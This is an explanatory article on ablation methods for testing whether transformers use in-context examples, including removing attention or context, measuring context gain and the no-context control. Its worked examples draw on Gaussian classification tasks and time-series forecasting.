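# Testing whether a transformer uses its in-context examples by removing attention blocks or context tokens

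## What does it mean for a transformer to use its examples?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction, and in ordinary use those weights then stay fixed. A trained model can still pick up a task from a few worked examples in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning (ICL), which means that examples in the input cause the model to do better at a task while its weights stay the same.

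A transformer's weights may already hold the answer, so it may not need the examples. To test whether it uses them, researchers remove part of the network or part of the input, which they call an ablation, and measure the effect on the answers.

An input with worked examples (a "few-shot" input) can be as small as this:

```
The hotel lost our booking -> bar
My sister passed her exam -> foo
The bus broke down in the rain -> bar
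We found the perfect flat -> foo
The film bored everyone ->
```

The last line is the query, which the model must answer, and the four lines above it are the context. The right continuation is "bar". Nothing in ordinary text connects "foo" with good news, so a model that reliably gets such queries right must take the pairing from the context. The experiments in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) use prompts of this form. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) uses the same nonsense labels to make prior knowledge of the labels useless.

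### The transformer block

The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each position has a running total, which is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each block adds the output of its attention sublayer and the output of its feedforward layer (also called an MLP) to the residual stream.

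The attention sublayer contains several heads that work in parallel. For position $i$, a head computes

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

and adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream there. Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are trained weights, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head works out those shares afresh for each input, by comparing the contents of the positions. The feedforward layer has a simpler form, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives as

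$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

with the same weights at every position. There is only one $x$ in that formula. The sum over $j$ in the attention formula is the only place where the content of one position can enter another.

In the foo/bar example, the model has to produce its answer at the final arrow, where the residual stream starts out with information only about an arrow. Everything about films, boredom and "bar" has to arrive through attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a "zero-layer" transformer, which has no blocks and so can predict the next token only from the present one. Putting feedforward layers back would not change this, since they also work on one position at a time. This restriction comes from how a standard transformer wires its feedforward layers. Feedforward networks that receive the whole context as a single input can learn in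 context, according to *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024).

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between token positions, so it is nearly true by construction that the model needs attention to use its examples. This leaves open how much of the computation happens in attention and how much in the feedforward layers, which can process the information attention brings in.

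### Why a correct answer is not enough

In-weights knowledge is what the model has stored in its trained parameters and can use without the examples. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the contrast with the word "green". A model can memorise that "green" is usually an adjective, but it can also work out from the surrounding words that "green" is a noun in a sentence about a child sitting on the main green. Both methods give the same answer for most sentences, so accuracy on ordinary sentences is not enough to tell which one the model is using.

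The problem is just as bad with few-shot inputs. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. The model got 90.4% right with an instruction and no examples, and 92.5% right with eight examples. It classified 86.4% of the sentences correctly both with and without examples. Anyone who saw only the 92.5% would credit the examples with much of the accuracy that came from the model's weights. On QQP, a set of question pairs to classify as paraphrases or not, the examples raised the same model's accuracy from 40.6% to 78.4%.

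Better tests set the two sources against each other or remove one of them. Anand and colleagues swapped nouns and adjectives to make sentences such as "The happy is dog", where a word's identity suggests one part of speech and its position suggests the other. They also replaced words with random embeddings, which carry no in-weights information. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses two probes on a small transformer that completes token pairs. One probe consists entirely of rare tokens, so the model can complete the pair only by looking it up in the context. The other consists of common tokens and omits the target pair from the context, so the model must rely on its weights.

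The balance between the sources can also shift during training. In the language models that Anand and colleagues followed, accuracy on the random embeddings rose early and then fell to chance. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model in which a gate chooses between an in-context and an in-weights predictor, and derives conditions under which in-context learning emerges and later fades. An ablation result therefore applies to a model at one point in its training, and the same architecture trained for longer might well give a different result.

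### Three things the phrase can mean

"The model uses its examples" could mean only that its output changes when the examples change. Gao and Gao tested this on three open-weight models of three to four billion parameters, using pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other. Exchanging the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout the context moved the margin by 7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B, 5.55 in SmolLM3-3B and 4.92 in Llama-3.2-3B, which reversed the preferred answer. On prompts with six examples, replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping its label, moved the margin by 2.87 nats. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class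 and length moved the margin by 0.08 nats. Without this comparison, a sceptic could attribute the larger shifts to any disturbance of the input.

Examples can change an answer without improving it. Krishna Kumar's SST-2 figures imply that the eight examples changed the answer on about 10% of the sentences, with roughly 6% going from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. To claim that the examples improve the answer, one has to compare the score with a no-context control, which is the same test with every example removed.

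Even when examples clearly improve a model's performance, the improvement is little evidence of what the model took from them. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that examples usually beat no examples, but that assigning their labels at random lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points across nearly all of 12 models. The examples had helped in some other way, by showing the available labels, the kind of text to expect or the format to follow. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition, where the examples call up something the model already knows, from task learning, where the model learns a new mapping from inputs to labels.

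The most ambitious claim is that the model runs a particular learning algorithm on the examples. Gao and Gao argue that it performs a kind of lookup. In their account, attention heads in the middle layers store, at each label, the class of the sentence before it. At the query, later heads find the labels whose stored class matches and copy them. To test this, they transplanted internal activations from one prompt into its partner, compared the damage from ablating heads with that from ablating random heads in the same layers, and injected the model's own internal signals by hand. Transplanting everything that attention takes from the label positions, at every layer, flipped the answer exactly as exchanging the labels in the prompt did, but they discounted this result because it would happen in any transformer, whatever its algorithm. Stronger evidence came from a narrower experiment in Qwen3-4B,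 where transplanting only the content that attention copies from those positions, in nine of the 36 layers, reproduced 86% of the flip.

Studies can easily fall short of that standard. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) chose a task whose best possible decision rule is known mathematically and showed that their model's outputs track it, but they describe their evidence about the internal mechanism as correlational.

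### Four removals

The experiments in this field mostly come down to four kinds of ablation.

| Removal | What it takes away | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One attention block | Movement of information between positions at one depth | Attention at every other depth, all feedforward layers, the whole input |
| All attention, so that only feedforward layers remain | Every route between positions | Separate processing of each position |
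| The whole context | Every example | The intact network and the query |
| A random fraction of the context | Each token, or each whole example, with probability 1 − *p* | The intact network, the query and, on average, a fraction *p* of the context |

"Attention block" here means the attention sublayer of one transformer block. Removing one may do little damage if other layers can carry the same information, but a lot if the mechanism spans several layers. For example, Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

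Removing all attention takes away more than the examples. In the foo/bar prompt, it also cuts the final arrow off from the query sentence, so the model could do no better than give the same answer to every query. A fall to chance would therefore not show whether the model had been using the examples. The comparison is cleaner when the whole query occupies one position, as in Chaudhry and Gadkari's task, where each item is a vector of 16 numbers. Removing the context has no such side effect, but it cannot show which part of the network handled the examples. Researchers need access to the weights to find that out, so most of the component-level evidence comes from open-weight models and from small models that researchers train for the purpose.

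Researchers can remove a component or an input in two ways. In a test-time ablation, they remove it from a finished model without further training to test what that model depends on. If they remove a component, they must also decide what to put in its place, such as zeros or an average output. In a retrained ablation, they train a new model from scratch without the component or input to test whether a model of this kind could manage without it.

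Removing information only at evaluation can give a very different result from removing it during training as well. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained small language models on Wikipedia text and altered a stretch of 512 tokens in the earlier context. A model trained on contexts with every word but the nouns deleted lost only 20% of the useful information that the stretch supplied for the next 256 tokens. Making such deletions only at evaluation did a lot of damage, even though they had prepared that model by training it on randomly truncated and padded contexts. Shuffling words within groups of three did comparatively little harm in both cases. The effect of a test-time ablation therefore combines the loss of information with the model's response to input unlike anything in its training.

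Retraining a model without a component avoids the disruption of removing it from a trained model, but the new model may solve the task in a way that the original never did. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) compares standard transformers with ones trained without feedforward layers, and finds that the models without them do worse mainly on tokens for which the context offers little help. This is good evidence about what attention can learn to do alone, but much weaker evidence about how attention and feedforward layers divide the work in a standard transformer, where they are trained together.

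### Context gain, and the share that survives

To compare ablations one needs a common scale. The context gain is the score with the full context minus the score with no context. The share of it that survives an ablation is

$$\text{share surviving} = \frac{S_{\text{ablated}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 80% with all its examples, 50% with none, and 65% after an ablation. The context gain is 30 points, and 15 of them remain after the ablation, so the remaining share is one half.

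The share of the gain that survives an ablation can't be interpreted without both the no-context score and the full-context score. With a full-context score of 80% and an ablated score of 65%, the ablation has removed the entire gain if the model also scores 65% with no examples. If it scores 20% with no examples, three quarters of the gain survives. Reporting only a 15-point drop doesn't distinguish these cases. The full-context score matters too. With a no-context score of 50%, an ablated score of 65% preserves half the gain when the full-context score is 80%, and 94% of it when the full-context score is 66%.

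Publishing the scores also lets readers see when the share is too sensitive to small errors to interpret. In Krishna Kumar's SST-2 figures, the gain from context is 2.1 points, so a one-point error in the ablated score would change the share by almost half. On QQP, where the gain is 37.8 points, the same error would change it by less than 3%.

O'Connor and Andreas instead measure the share that an ablation destroys, which they compute from the probability that the model gives to the actual next word. Min and colleagues report the surviving share directly. With every label in the examples wrong, between 92% and 100% of the improvement remained in three of their four combinations of model and task type. Both shares can fall below zero or exceed one. O'Connor and Andreas found that a model trained with only the content words of distant context predicted better than one trained with the full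 text, probably because it overfitted less. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus, the model GPT-J did significantly worse in one setting than with no examples at all, which makes the surviving share negative.

Removing part of the network can change the floor. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that ablating most attention heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning. The ablations had made the model worse at ordinary prediction, so there were more tokens that context could help it predict. In the numerical example, suppose the damaged network scores 65% with its examples and 30% without them. Half of the original 30-point gain survives if we measure from the intact model's floor, but the gain grows to 35 points if we measure from the damaged model's own floor. The first measure mixes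 general damage with lost use of the context, while the second can make a damaged model look like a better learner. An experiment that ablates a component should therefore run the no-context control on both the damaged and intact networks.

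## What does a full set of ablations show on a task with a known best answer?

Interpreting a surviving share requires a floor and a ceiling, which researchers have to measure when they use natural text. Chaudhry and Gadkari built two artificial tasks where both can be derived from the rules that generate the data. They trained a small transformer on each task, then trained variants on the first task with one feature changed at a time.

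The transformer has two layers, each with four attention heads and a feedforward layer. Each input, called an episode, consists of 32 labelled examples and a query. An example is a list of 16 numbers with a label of 0 or 1. The model turns the numbers into one vector and the label into another, then adds them, so each example takes up one position. The query is a list of 16 numbers whose label the model has to predict. Every episode has a new classification rule, so the weights cannot store the answers.

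### The two tasks and their best rules

In Task A, the two classes are clouds of points with different centres. Each episode has a random direction $\mu$, which is a vector of length 1, and a random shift $k$, whose 16 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 3. The points scatter around their centres with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate:

$$x \mid y=1 \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(k+\mu,\, I), \qquad x \mid y=0 \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(k-\mu,\, I)$$

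In Task B, both clouds are centred at zero and differ only in spread. Their standard deviations, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, are random numbers between 0.5 and 3.

The best classifier compares how probable the query is under each class. The logarithm of that ratio is the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), and the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that the best decision depends on the query only through it. The two classes are equally common here, so the best answer is 1 whenever the LLR is positive. For Task A it works out as

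$$\Lambda(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-k+\mu\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-k-\mu\rVert^2 = 2\,\mu^\top (x-k)$$

The rule subtracts the shift from the query and checks which way the remainder points along $\mu$. The model has to estimate both the shift and $\mu$ from the examples. A classifier that uses the exact $\mu$ but doesn't correct for the shift would score only about 62%, because the shift adds nine times as much variance along $\mu$ as the ordinary scatter does.

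For Task B, with $d = 16$ numbers per point,

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\right)$$

The squared length is the only feature of the query that matters. If $\sigma_0 = 1$ and $\sigma_1 = 2$, the rule outputs 1 when the squared length exceeds about 29.6, which lies between the class averages of 16 and 64. In an episode with the two spreads swapped, the same query gets the opposite answer.

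### Why the floor is exactly 50%

No classifier that sees all the points in an episode of Task A but none of the labels can average better than 50% accuracy, whatever its size or training time. Replacing $\mu$ with $-\mu$ and swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout leaves every point unchanged, and the data-generating process produces the original and reversed episodes equally often. So for any set of points, the query is equally likely to belong to either class. Task B has the same symmetry, since swapping $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ also swaps the labels and leaves the points unchanged.

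The same limit applies to a model that sees only the query. The no-context control and the removal of all attention both leave the model with only the query, so neither needs an experiment.

Accuracy reliably above 50% therefore proves that the model uses the labelled examples. On the film reviews in SST-2, by contrast, a language model did almost as well without labelled examples as with them.

Chaudhry and Gadkari trained one model with every context label set to zero, which scored 50.2%, and another with the labels shuffled, which scored 49.6%. The symmetry argument already implies chance accuracy, so these ablations are more useful as a check on the experiment than as evidence about transformers. A score of 60% without labels would have meant that a flaw in the data or code was leaking the answer.

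### The ablation table

Each row below describes separately trained models on Task A, with the average over three random seeds and a 95% confidence interval.

| Condition | Training accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.5 ± 1.1 | 78.3 ± 0.3 |
| No positional embeddings | 77.5 ± 1.1 | 78.2 ± 0.5 |
| Random, frozen positional embeddings | 77.5 ± 1.2 | 78.1 ± 0.6 |
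| Examples in shuffled order, labels attached | 77.5 ± 1.0 | 78.0 ± 0.6 |
| All attention weights frozen | 49.9 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 0.7 |
| Query and key weights frozen | 49.7 ± 0.1 | 49.6 ± 1.3 |
| Points and labels at separate positions | 49.8 ± 0.3 | 49.4 ± 1.2 |
| No labels | 50.0 ± 0.1 | 50.2 ± 1.6 |
| Shuffled labels | 49.8 ± 0.2 | 49.6 ± 1.3 |
| Longer context | 75.4 ± 4.7 | 75.9 ± 4.3 |
| 10% of labels flipped | 67.7 ± 11.2 | 70.2 ± 11.6 |
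| 20% of labels flipped | 52.1 ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 5.7 |
| 40% of labels flipped | 49.7 ± 0.2 | 49.7 ± 1.4 |

The rows about order show that removing positional embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence, does not measurably hurt performance. The examples in an episode are independent of one another, so their order holds no information. Chaudhry and Gadkari conclude that the model treats the context as a set. But the model was retrained without the embeddings, so the result shows only that a model can learn the task without them.

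### How much of the gap to the oracle is real?

The study's upper bound is the accuracy of an oracle, a classifier that computes the LLR from the true $\mu$ and $k$. The oracle scored 84.6 ± 1.0% on Task A, which agrees with the exact value of $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model scored 6.3 points lower than the oracle, and Chaudhry and Gadkari take this as a sign that the model approximates the best rule.

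However, the oracle is given the true parameters, while the model has to estimate them from 32 noisy examples. A fairer ceiling is the accuracy of an ideal learner given the same examples. The estimate below is calculated from the task definition and does not appear in the paper.

Take the average of the class 1 examples and the average of the class 0 examples. Half the difference between them estimates $\mu$, and their midpoint estimates $k$. With $N$ examples split evenly between the classes, each estimate has an error variance of $1/N$ in every coordinate. The estimated direction has a length of about 1 along the true $\mu$, plus errors in the other $d-1$ directions whose squared length adds up to about $(d-1)/N$. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is then roughly

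$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d-1)/N}}$$

Measured along the estimated direction, the separation between the classes shrinks by this factor. The error in the midpoint raises the variance of the query's position from 1 to $1+1/N$. The expected accuracy is therefore about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+1/N}}\right)$$

With $N = 32$ and $d = 16$, $r$ is 0.825 and the accuracy is about 79%. No learner could do much better. When the classes are the same size, the uncertainty about $\mu$ that remains after seeing the examples is spread evenly around the estimate, so an optimal learner would make practically the same decisions.

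The model's 78.3% is thus within about a point of what 32 examples allow. Roughly five points of its 6.3-point gap to the oracle come from the finite context, and another half point comes from sampling error in the oracle's score. The finite context also explains most of the paper's second sign of approximation, the correlation of only 0.86 between the model's outputs and the true LLR. By similar arithmetic, the averaging rule's scores would correlate with the true LLR at only about 0.89.

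On Task B the model scored 83.0 ± 0.5% against the oracle's 84.0 ± 1.0%. The examples in Task B are more informative than those in the first task, so this small gap doesn't show that the model learned Task B better. Each example contributes 16 numbers to the estimate of a single standard deviation, so 16 examples per class are enough to estimate it to within about 4%. An ideal learner would therefore lose very little accuracy by estimating the standard deviations instead of knowing them.

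A change in the test data gives better evidence that the model only approximates the best rule. When Chaudhry and Gadkari tripled the standard deviation of the shift to 9 without retraining, accuracy on Task A fell to 64.7 ± 4.8% and the correlation with the true LLR fell to 0.57. The averaging rule would still have scored about 79%, because it subtracts the shift whatever its size. The method the model learned seems to work mainly for shifts of the sizes used in training.

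### When accuracy collapses but the information remains

The same calculation shows that some of the collapses in the table are not losses of information. If a fraction $q$ of the labels is wrong, the class averages move towards each other, and the half-difference shrinks to $s = 1-2q$ of its length while its errors stay about the same. The cosine becomes

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+(d-1)/N}}$$

and the rest of the formula does not change.

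| Labels flipped | Accuracy of the averaging rule (calculated) | Accuracy of the model (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 78.3 ± 0.3% |
| 10% | 77% | 70.2 ± 11.6% |
| 20% | 74% | 53.3 ± 5.7% |
| 40% | 61% | 49.7 ± 1.4% |

With a fifth of the labels flipped, simple averaging would lose about five points, but the model loses nearly everything. Chaudhry and Gadkari say the labels were flipped during training. If the validation labels were clean, an even higher score was possible.

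The model scored 49.4% with points and labels at separate positions, even though separating them removes no information. Few-shot prompts ordinarily use this format, as in the foo/bar example, where each label follows its sentence. Separating them makes the task harder to learn, because the model first has to connect each label with the point before it. Language models routinely do this, so the result is little evidence that transformers need the combined format. This small model might just not have found the solution in 20 epochs of training.

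Training accuracy supports that reading. The data generator makes new episodes throughout training, so a model that scores at chance on them never learned the task, rather than memorising the training set and failing to generalise. The intervals also support it. With 10% noise, the interval is almost 40 times as wide as the full model's, which suggests that some runs learned much more than others. The model with a longer context did slightly worse and varied more, although extra examples can only help an ideal learner. The averaging rule would score about 81% with 64 examples.

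A score of 50% can therefore mean either that the input no longer contains the answer, as when the labels are missing, or that training failed on an input that does contain it. Here we can tell which from the calculation, but no such calculation exists for most natural tasks.

### Frozen attention is not removed attention

Two more variants perform at chance. In one, Chaudhry and Gadkari froze all the attention weights at their random starting values and trained only the feedforward layers and the embeddings. In the other, they froze only the query and key weights, which determine how much attention each position gives to the others. They conclude that the model must learn a measure of similarity suited to the task.

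Attention with random weights still moves information between positions, so the query receives a scrambled mixture of the examples that later layers can use, unlike in a model without attention. The averaging rule also needs no measure of similarity, because it gives all the examples equal weight. In principle, the first feedforward layer could combine each example's numbers with its label, the second attention layer could deliver a rough average to the query even with random weights, and the last feedforward layer could compare that average with the query. Nobody has shown that a model of this size could learn to do this. But while this remains possible, the collapse may be another failure of training, and the result does not establish that the task requires a learned measure of similarity.

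*Why Attention Fails* (2025) separates the two kinds of change more cleanly in time-series forecasting. It compares models whose attention contributes nothing with models whose attention takes a plain average over all positions. Neither change made much difference on most datasets. On the electricity and road-traffic datasets, the models with no attention did slightly worse, while the models with plain averaging kept their performance. Forecasting on those two datasets seems to have benefited from mixing the positions, whether or not attention could weight some positions more than others.

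### Does the model average the labels of similar examples?

A learner could also skip the estimation of $\mu$ and $k$ and give the query the label of whichever examples resemble it most. To test this, Chaudhry and Gadkari compared the model's outputs with a standard formula for such averaging, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator:

$$\hat{y}(x_q) = \frac{\sum_i e^{x_q^\top x_i}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{x_q^\top x_i}}$$

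The correlation was weak, at about 0.33, and they conclude that the model does not simply smooth labels by raw similarity.

That conclusion is correct, but it rules out very little. In Task A, most of each vector is the shift $k$, which all the points in an episode share. The product $x_q^\top x_i$ therefore depends mainly on how far example $i$ lies along $k$, which has nothing to do with its class. The exponential then tends to put almost all the weight on one or two examples, so any model that performs well on the task should correlate poorly with this formula. Chaudhry and Gadkari acknowledge that the formula cannot handle the shift unless someone centres the data first.

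With centring, the contrast between averaging labels and estimating a statistic largely disappears. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average of all the examples, and let $s_i$ be $+1$ for class 1 and $-1$ for class 0. When the classes are the same size, the averaging rule from the previous calculation answers 1 whenever

$$\sum_i s_i\,(x_i-\bar{x})^\top (x_q-\bar{x}) > 0$$

This is a vote in which each example counts in proportion to its similarity to the query. In this sense, a model that follows the best rule on Task A is also averaging the labels, weighted by similarity.

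The study also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate states to see how far the answer has formed. On Task A, the intermediate states correlated with the true LLR before the final output, while on Task B the correlation stayed near zero until the end. In the first layer, some heads wrote strongly in the direction of the final answer on Task A (an alignment above 0.7), but no head exceeded 0.26 on Task B.

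Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest that the heads contribute directly to the prediction on the first task, and that on the second, Task B, the early layer prepares quantities such as the squared length for later use. But a first-layer head with low alignment on Task B could be doing this preparation or doing nothing. Removing attention from the first layer alone would help distinguish these possibilities, but their ablations do not include this test.

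### A forecasting model with most of the removals

*In-context Time Series Predictor* (Lu, Sun and Yang, 2024) comes close to running all four removals on one model, a three-layer transformer that forecasts time series. Each context token is a worked example from earlier in the data, with 512 consecutive values and the values that followed them. The query token holds the latest 512 values and a blank where the forecast should go. Because the whole query is in one token, it stays complete when attention is removed.

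One ablation removed all the transformer blocks, another only the attention, a third all the context tokens, and a fourth a random share of the context tokens. None removed just one attention block. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better), averaged over four forecast lengths, on a weather dataset and on ETTm2, which has seven series of readings from power-grid equipment.

| Version | Weather | ETTm2 |
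|---|---|---|
| No transformer blocks | 0.241 | 0.254 |
| Feedforward layers only | 0.226 | 0.252 |
| All blocks, no context | 0.225 | 0.254 |
| 25% of context tokens | 0.223 | 0.251 |
| 50% of context tokens | 0.220 | 0.250 |
| 75% of context tokens | 0.219 | 0.248 |
| Full model | 0.218 | 0.247 |

On ETTm2, even the version with no blocks, which amounts to a linear formula, forecasts almost as well as the full model. Adding attention without examples doesn't improve on the feedforward layers alone. Adding the examples lowers the error by 0.007, about 3%, on both Weather and ETTm2. That gain appears to grow with the number of examples. With half the context tokens, 71% of it remains on Weather and 57% on ETTm2.

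The differences are too small to support such percentages. The table has no confidence intervals, but Lu and colleagues report the no-context control in two places, and on ETTm2 its error is 0.254 in one and 0.251 in the other. Using the second value reduces the gain from context from 0.007 to 0.004, and the share of that gain that remains with half the tokens falls from 57% to 25%. On Weather, both averages are 0.225, but only because differences of up to 0.005 at individual forecast lengths cancel out. Repeated runs are therefore needed to support the claim that using a quarter to a half of the tokens is significantly better than using none.

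Overlap between examples also makes the token ablations harder to interpret. The main experiments start a new example every eight time steps, so neighbouring examples share nearly all their values, and dropping half the tokens at random removes much less than half of the history. In a separate test with a new example only every 256 steps, the error on Weather was still 0.220.

Removing the context also hides part of the recent past, because the examples cover more history than the query does. Another test therefore used only distant examples, from the oldest part of a 4,096-step history. With 75% of these, the error was 0.221 on Weather and 0.249 on ETTm2, lower than with no context and higher than with the full context. If those differences are real, the examples provide more than a longer view of the recent past.

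Removing the examples has the clearest effect when the weights contain less of the answer. Lu and colleagues trained one model on ETTm2 and another on a related dataset, ETTm1, and tested both on ETTm2 at the shortest forecast length. Removing the examples raised the error from 0.160 to 0.166 for the model trained on ETTm2, and from 0.168 to 0.208 for the model trained on ETTm1. They caution that the first model's weights already encode how the seven series relate to one another, so even its small gain from context may not be pure in-context learning. They regard the second model's result as the real demonstration of in-context learning.

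The effect is large, though the model may not be learning from the examples what Lu and colleagues suggest. They stress that each series benefits most from examples of itself, and in their figures it does, but by a narrow margin. For the seventh series, the error was 0.140 without examples, 0.074 with its own, and between 0.076 and 0.085 with examples from any one of the other six. Across all the series, examples from a single series recovered between 65% and 88% of the gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from something all seven share, perhaps the general character of the new dataset.

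A more sceptical explanation is that the model performs badly with an empty context simply because it was trained with examples. That probably explains only part of the effect, since the same removal raised the error by only 4% in the model trained on ETTm2.

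## What happens when all the examples are removed or replaced?

Removing the examples always changes something else about the input, so the context gain does not isolate what the examples contribute. Deleting the four examples from the foo/bar prompt leaves just "The film bored everyone ->". This removes the pairing of "foo" with good news, but it also removes any sign that the answer should be a nonsense word. It also moves the query from the end of a longer input to the start of a short one.

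### Ways to build a no-context control

Other controls avoid some of these changes but bring in new ones.

| Control | What it preserves | What it changes besides the information |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the examples | The trained model and the text of the query | Length, the query's position, and any hint about the form of the answer |
| Mask the examples by blocking attention to them | Length and position | The number of positions that attention can draw on; any later position that the mask misses can still pass the examples on |
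| Put padding in their place | Length and position | The input looks strange to a model that never trained with padding |
| Put random tokens in their place | Length and position | The model may react to the new tokens |
| Insert examples from another task | Roughly the length and the question-and-answer layout | The context now suggests the wrong task, and perhaps the wrong labels |
| Retrain without context | A match between training and test inputs | Every weight in the model |

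A query without examples is a fairly ordinary input for a pretrained language model, which was trained on many short texts, but it may be unusual for a small model trained only on inputs with examples. One remedy is to train a single model for both conditions. In *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) did this with translation models that can use neighbouring sentences as context. They randomly varied the amount of context during training, then scored the same model with and without it. With two separate models, a difference in architecture, training or random seed could have been mistaken for an effect of context.

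Measuring a language model's no-context score can take almost no extra computation, because the model also predicts the labels inside the examples. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, used this to get a model's predictions after zero examples, one example, two examples and so on from a single pass through a long prompt.

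### How many bits are the examples worth?

Accuracy only registers which answer the model ranks first. Log loss also registers its confidence: it is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, measured in bits. Let $X$ be the query, $C$ the context and $Y$ the answer. The average log loss of any predictor equals the entropy of the answer given the inputs, plus a penalty (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) that is zero only if the predictor's probabilities are exactly right. An ideal predictor pays no penalty, so the context lowers its loss by

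$$H(Y\mid X) - H(Y\mid X,C) = I(Y;C\mid X)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the context, given the query. *From Association to Decision Value* (2026) derives the same identity for predicting demonstrated actions with and without a stated goal, and notes that the identity is not a theorem about what a finite model will learn.

Suppose a fair coin decides, for each prompt, whether "foo" marks good news or bad. The context contains one example, and its label is wrong one time in ten. Without the example, both answers are equally likely, so the ideal loss is 1 bit. With it, the ideal predictor gives 90% to the answer that the example indicates, and its loss is

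$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

The example is therefore worth about 0.531 bits.

A real model can extract the right answer from the example and still not show this gain. The models below differ only in confidence. They all choose the answer the example indicates, so they score 90%, up from 50% without the example.

| Probability on the indicated answer | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Gain from the example (bits) |
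|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.677 | 0.323 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 1.329 | −0.329 |

The measured gain can also be far too large. A language model given only "The film bored everyone ->" might assign "foo" and "bar" a probability of one in a thousand each, for a loss of almost 10 bits. If adding the example lowers the loss to 0.469 bits, the gain is about 9.5 bits, but nearly 9 come from learning that the answer is one of these two words. To isolate the mapping, a researcher can rescale the two labels' probabilities to add up to 1. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates the two components by tracking two margins through a model's layers. The margin between the correct and incorrect labels became positive after only a few layers, while the margin between the labels and irrelevant words became positive much later.

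Fernandes and colleagues' measure for real models, which they call conditional cross-mutual information, is the average of

$$\log \frac{q(y\mid x,C)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

over a test set, where $q$ is the model's probability. It matches the true mutual information only if the model's probabilities are perfect. A low value may mean that the context contains little information or that the model cannot extract it. O'Connor and Andreas give the example of a text that states a user's hashed password and later the password itself. The hash nearly determines the password, so an ideal predictor would gain a great deal from it, but no practical predictor can reverse the hash.

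### When a model scores well without examples

Llama's 90.4% on film reviews with no examples has several possible explanations. The model may have learned to judge sentiment. The sentences and their labels may also have been in its training text, which is a real risk with public benchmarks. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found contamination levels between 1% and 45% across widely used benchmarks. On some tests, a model can also score well by always giving the most common label, which scores 80% if that label is correct 80% of the time. Kossen and colleagues therefore compare their models with guesses based only on how common each label is.

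Replacing the test items with new ones lowers the no-context score if the model had memorised the old ones, and balancing the labels lowers it if the model was exploiting their frequencies. If the score stays high after both changes, the model can probably do the task without examples.

A low score without examples also doesn't show that the model can't do the task. Min and colleagues paired unlabelled inputs with random labels and got nearly the full benefit of correctly labelled examples, which suggests that the models could already do much of the task but that the query alone didn't elicit this ability.

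Using invented labels rules out most of these explanations. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* replaces ordinary labels with numbers, letters or symbols. Even these can hint at the class, because the models tended to associate "0" with negative sentiment. The experiments therefore randomly reassign the labels to classes for every prompt. This creates the same symmetry as in the Gaussian tasks, so no model can beat chance without the examples.

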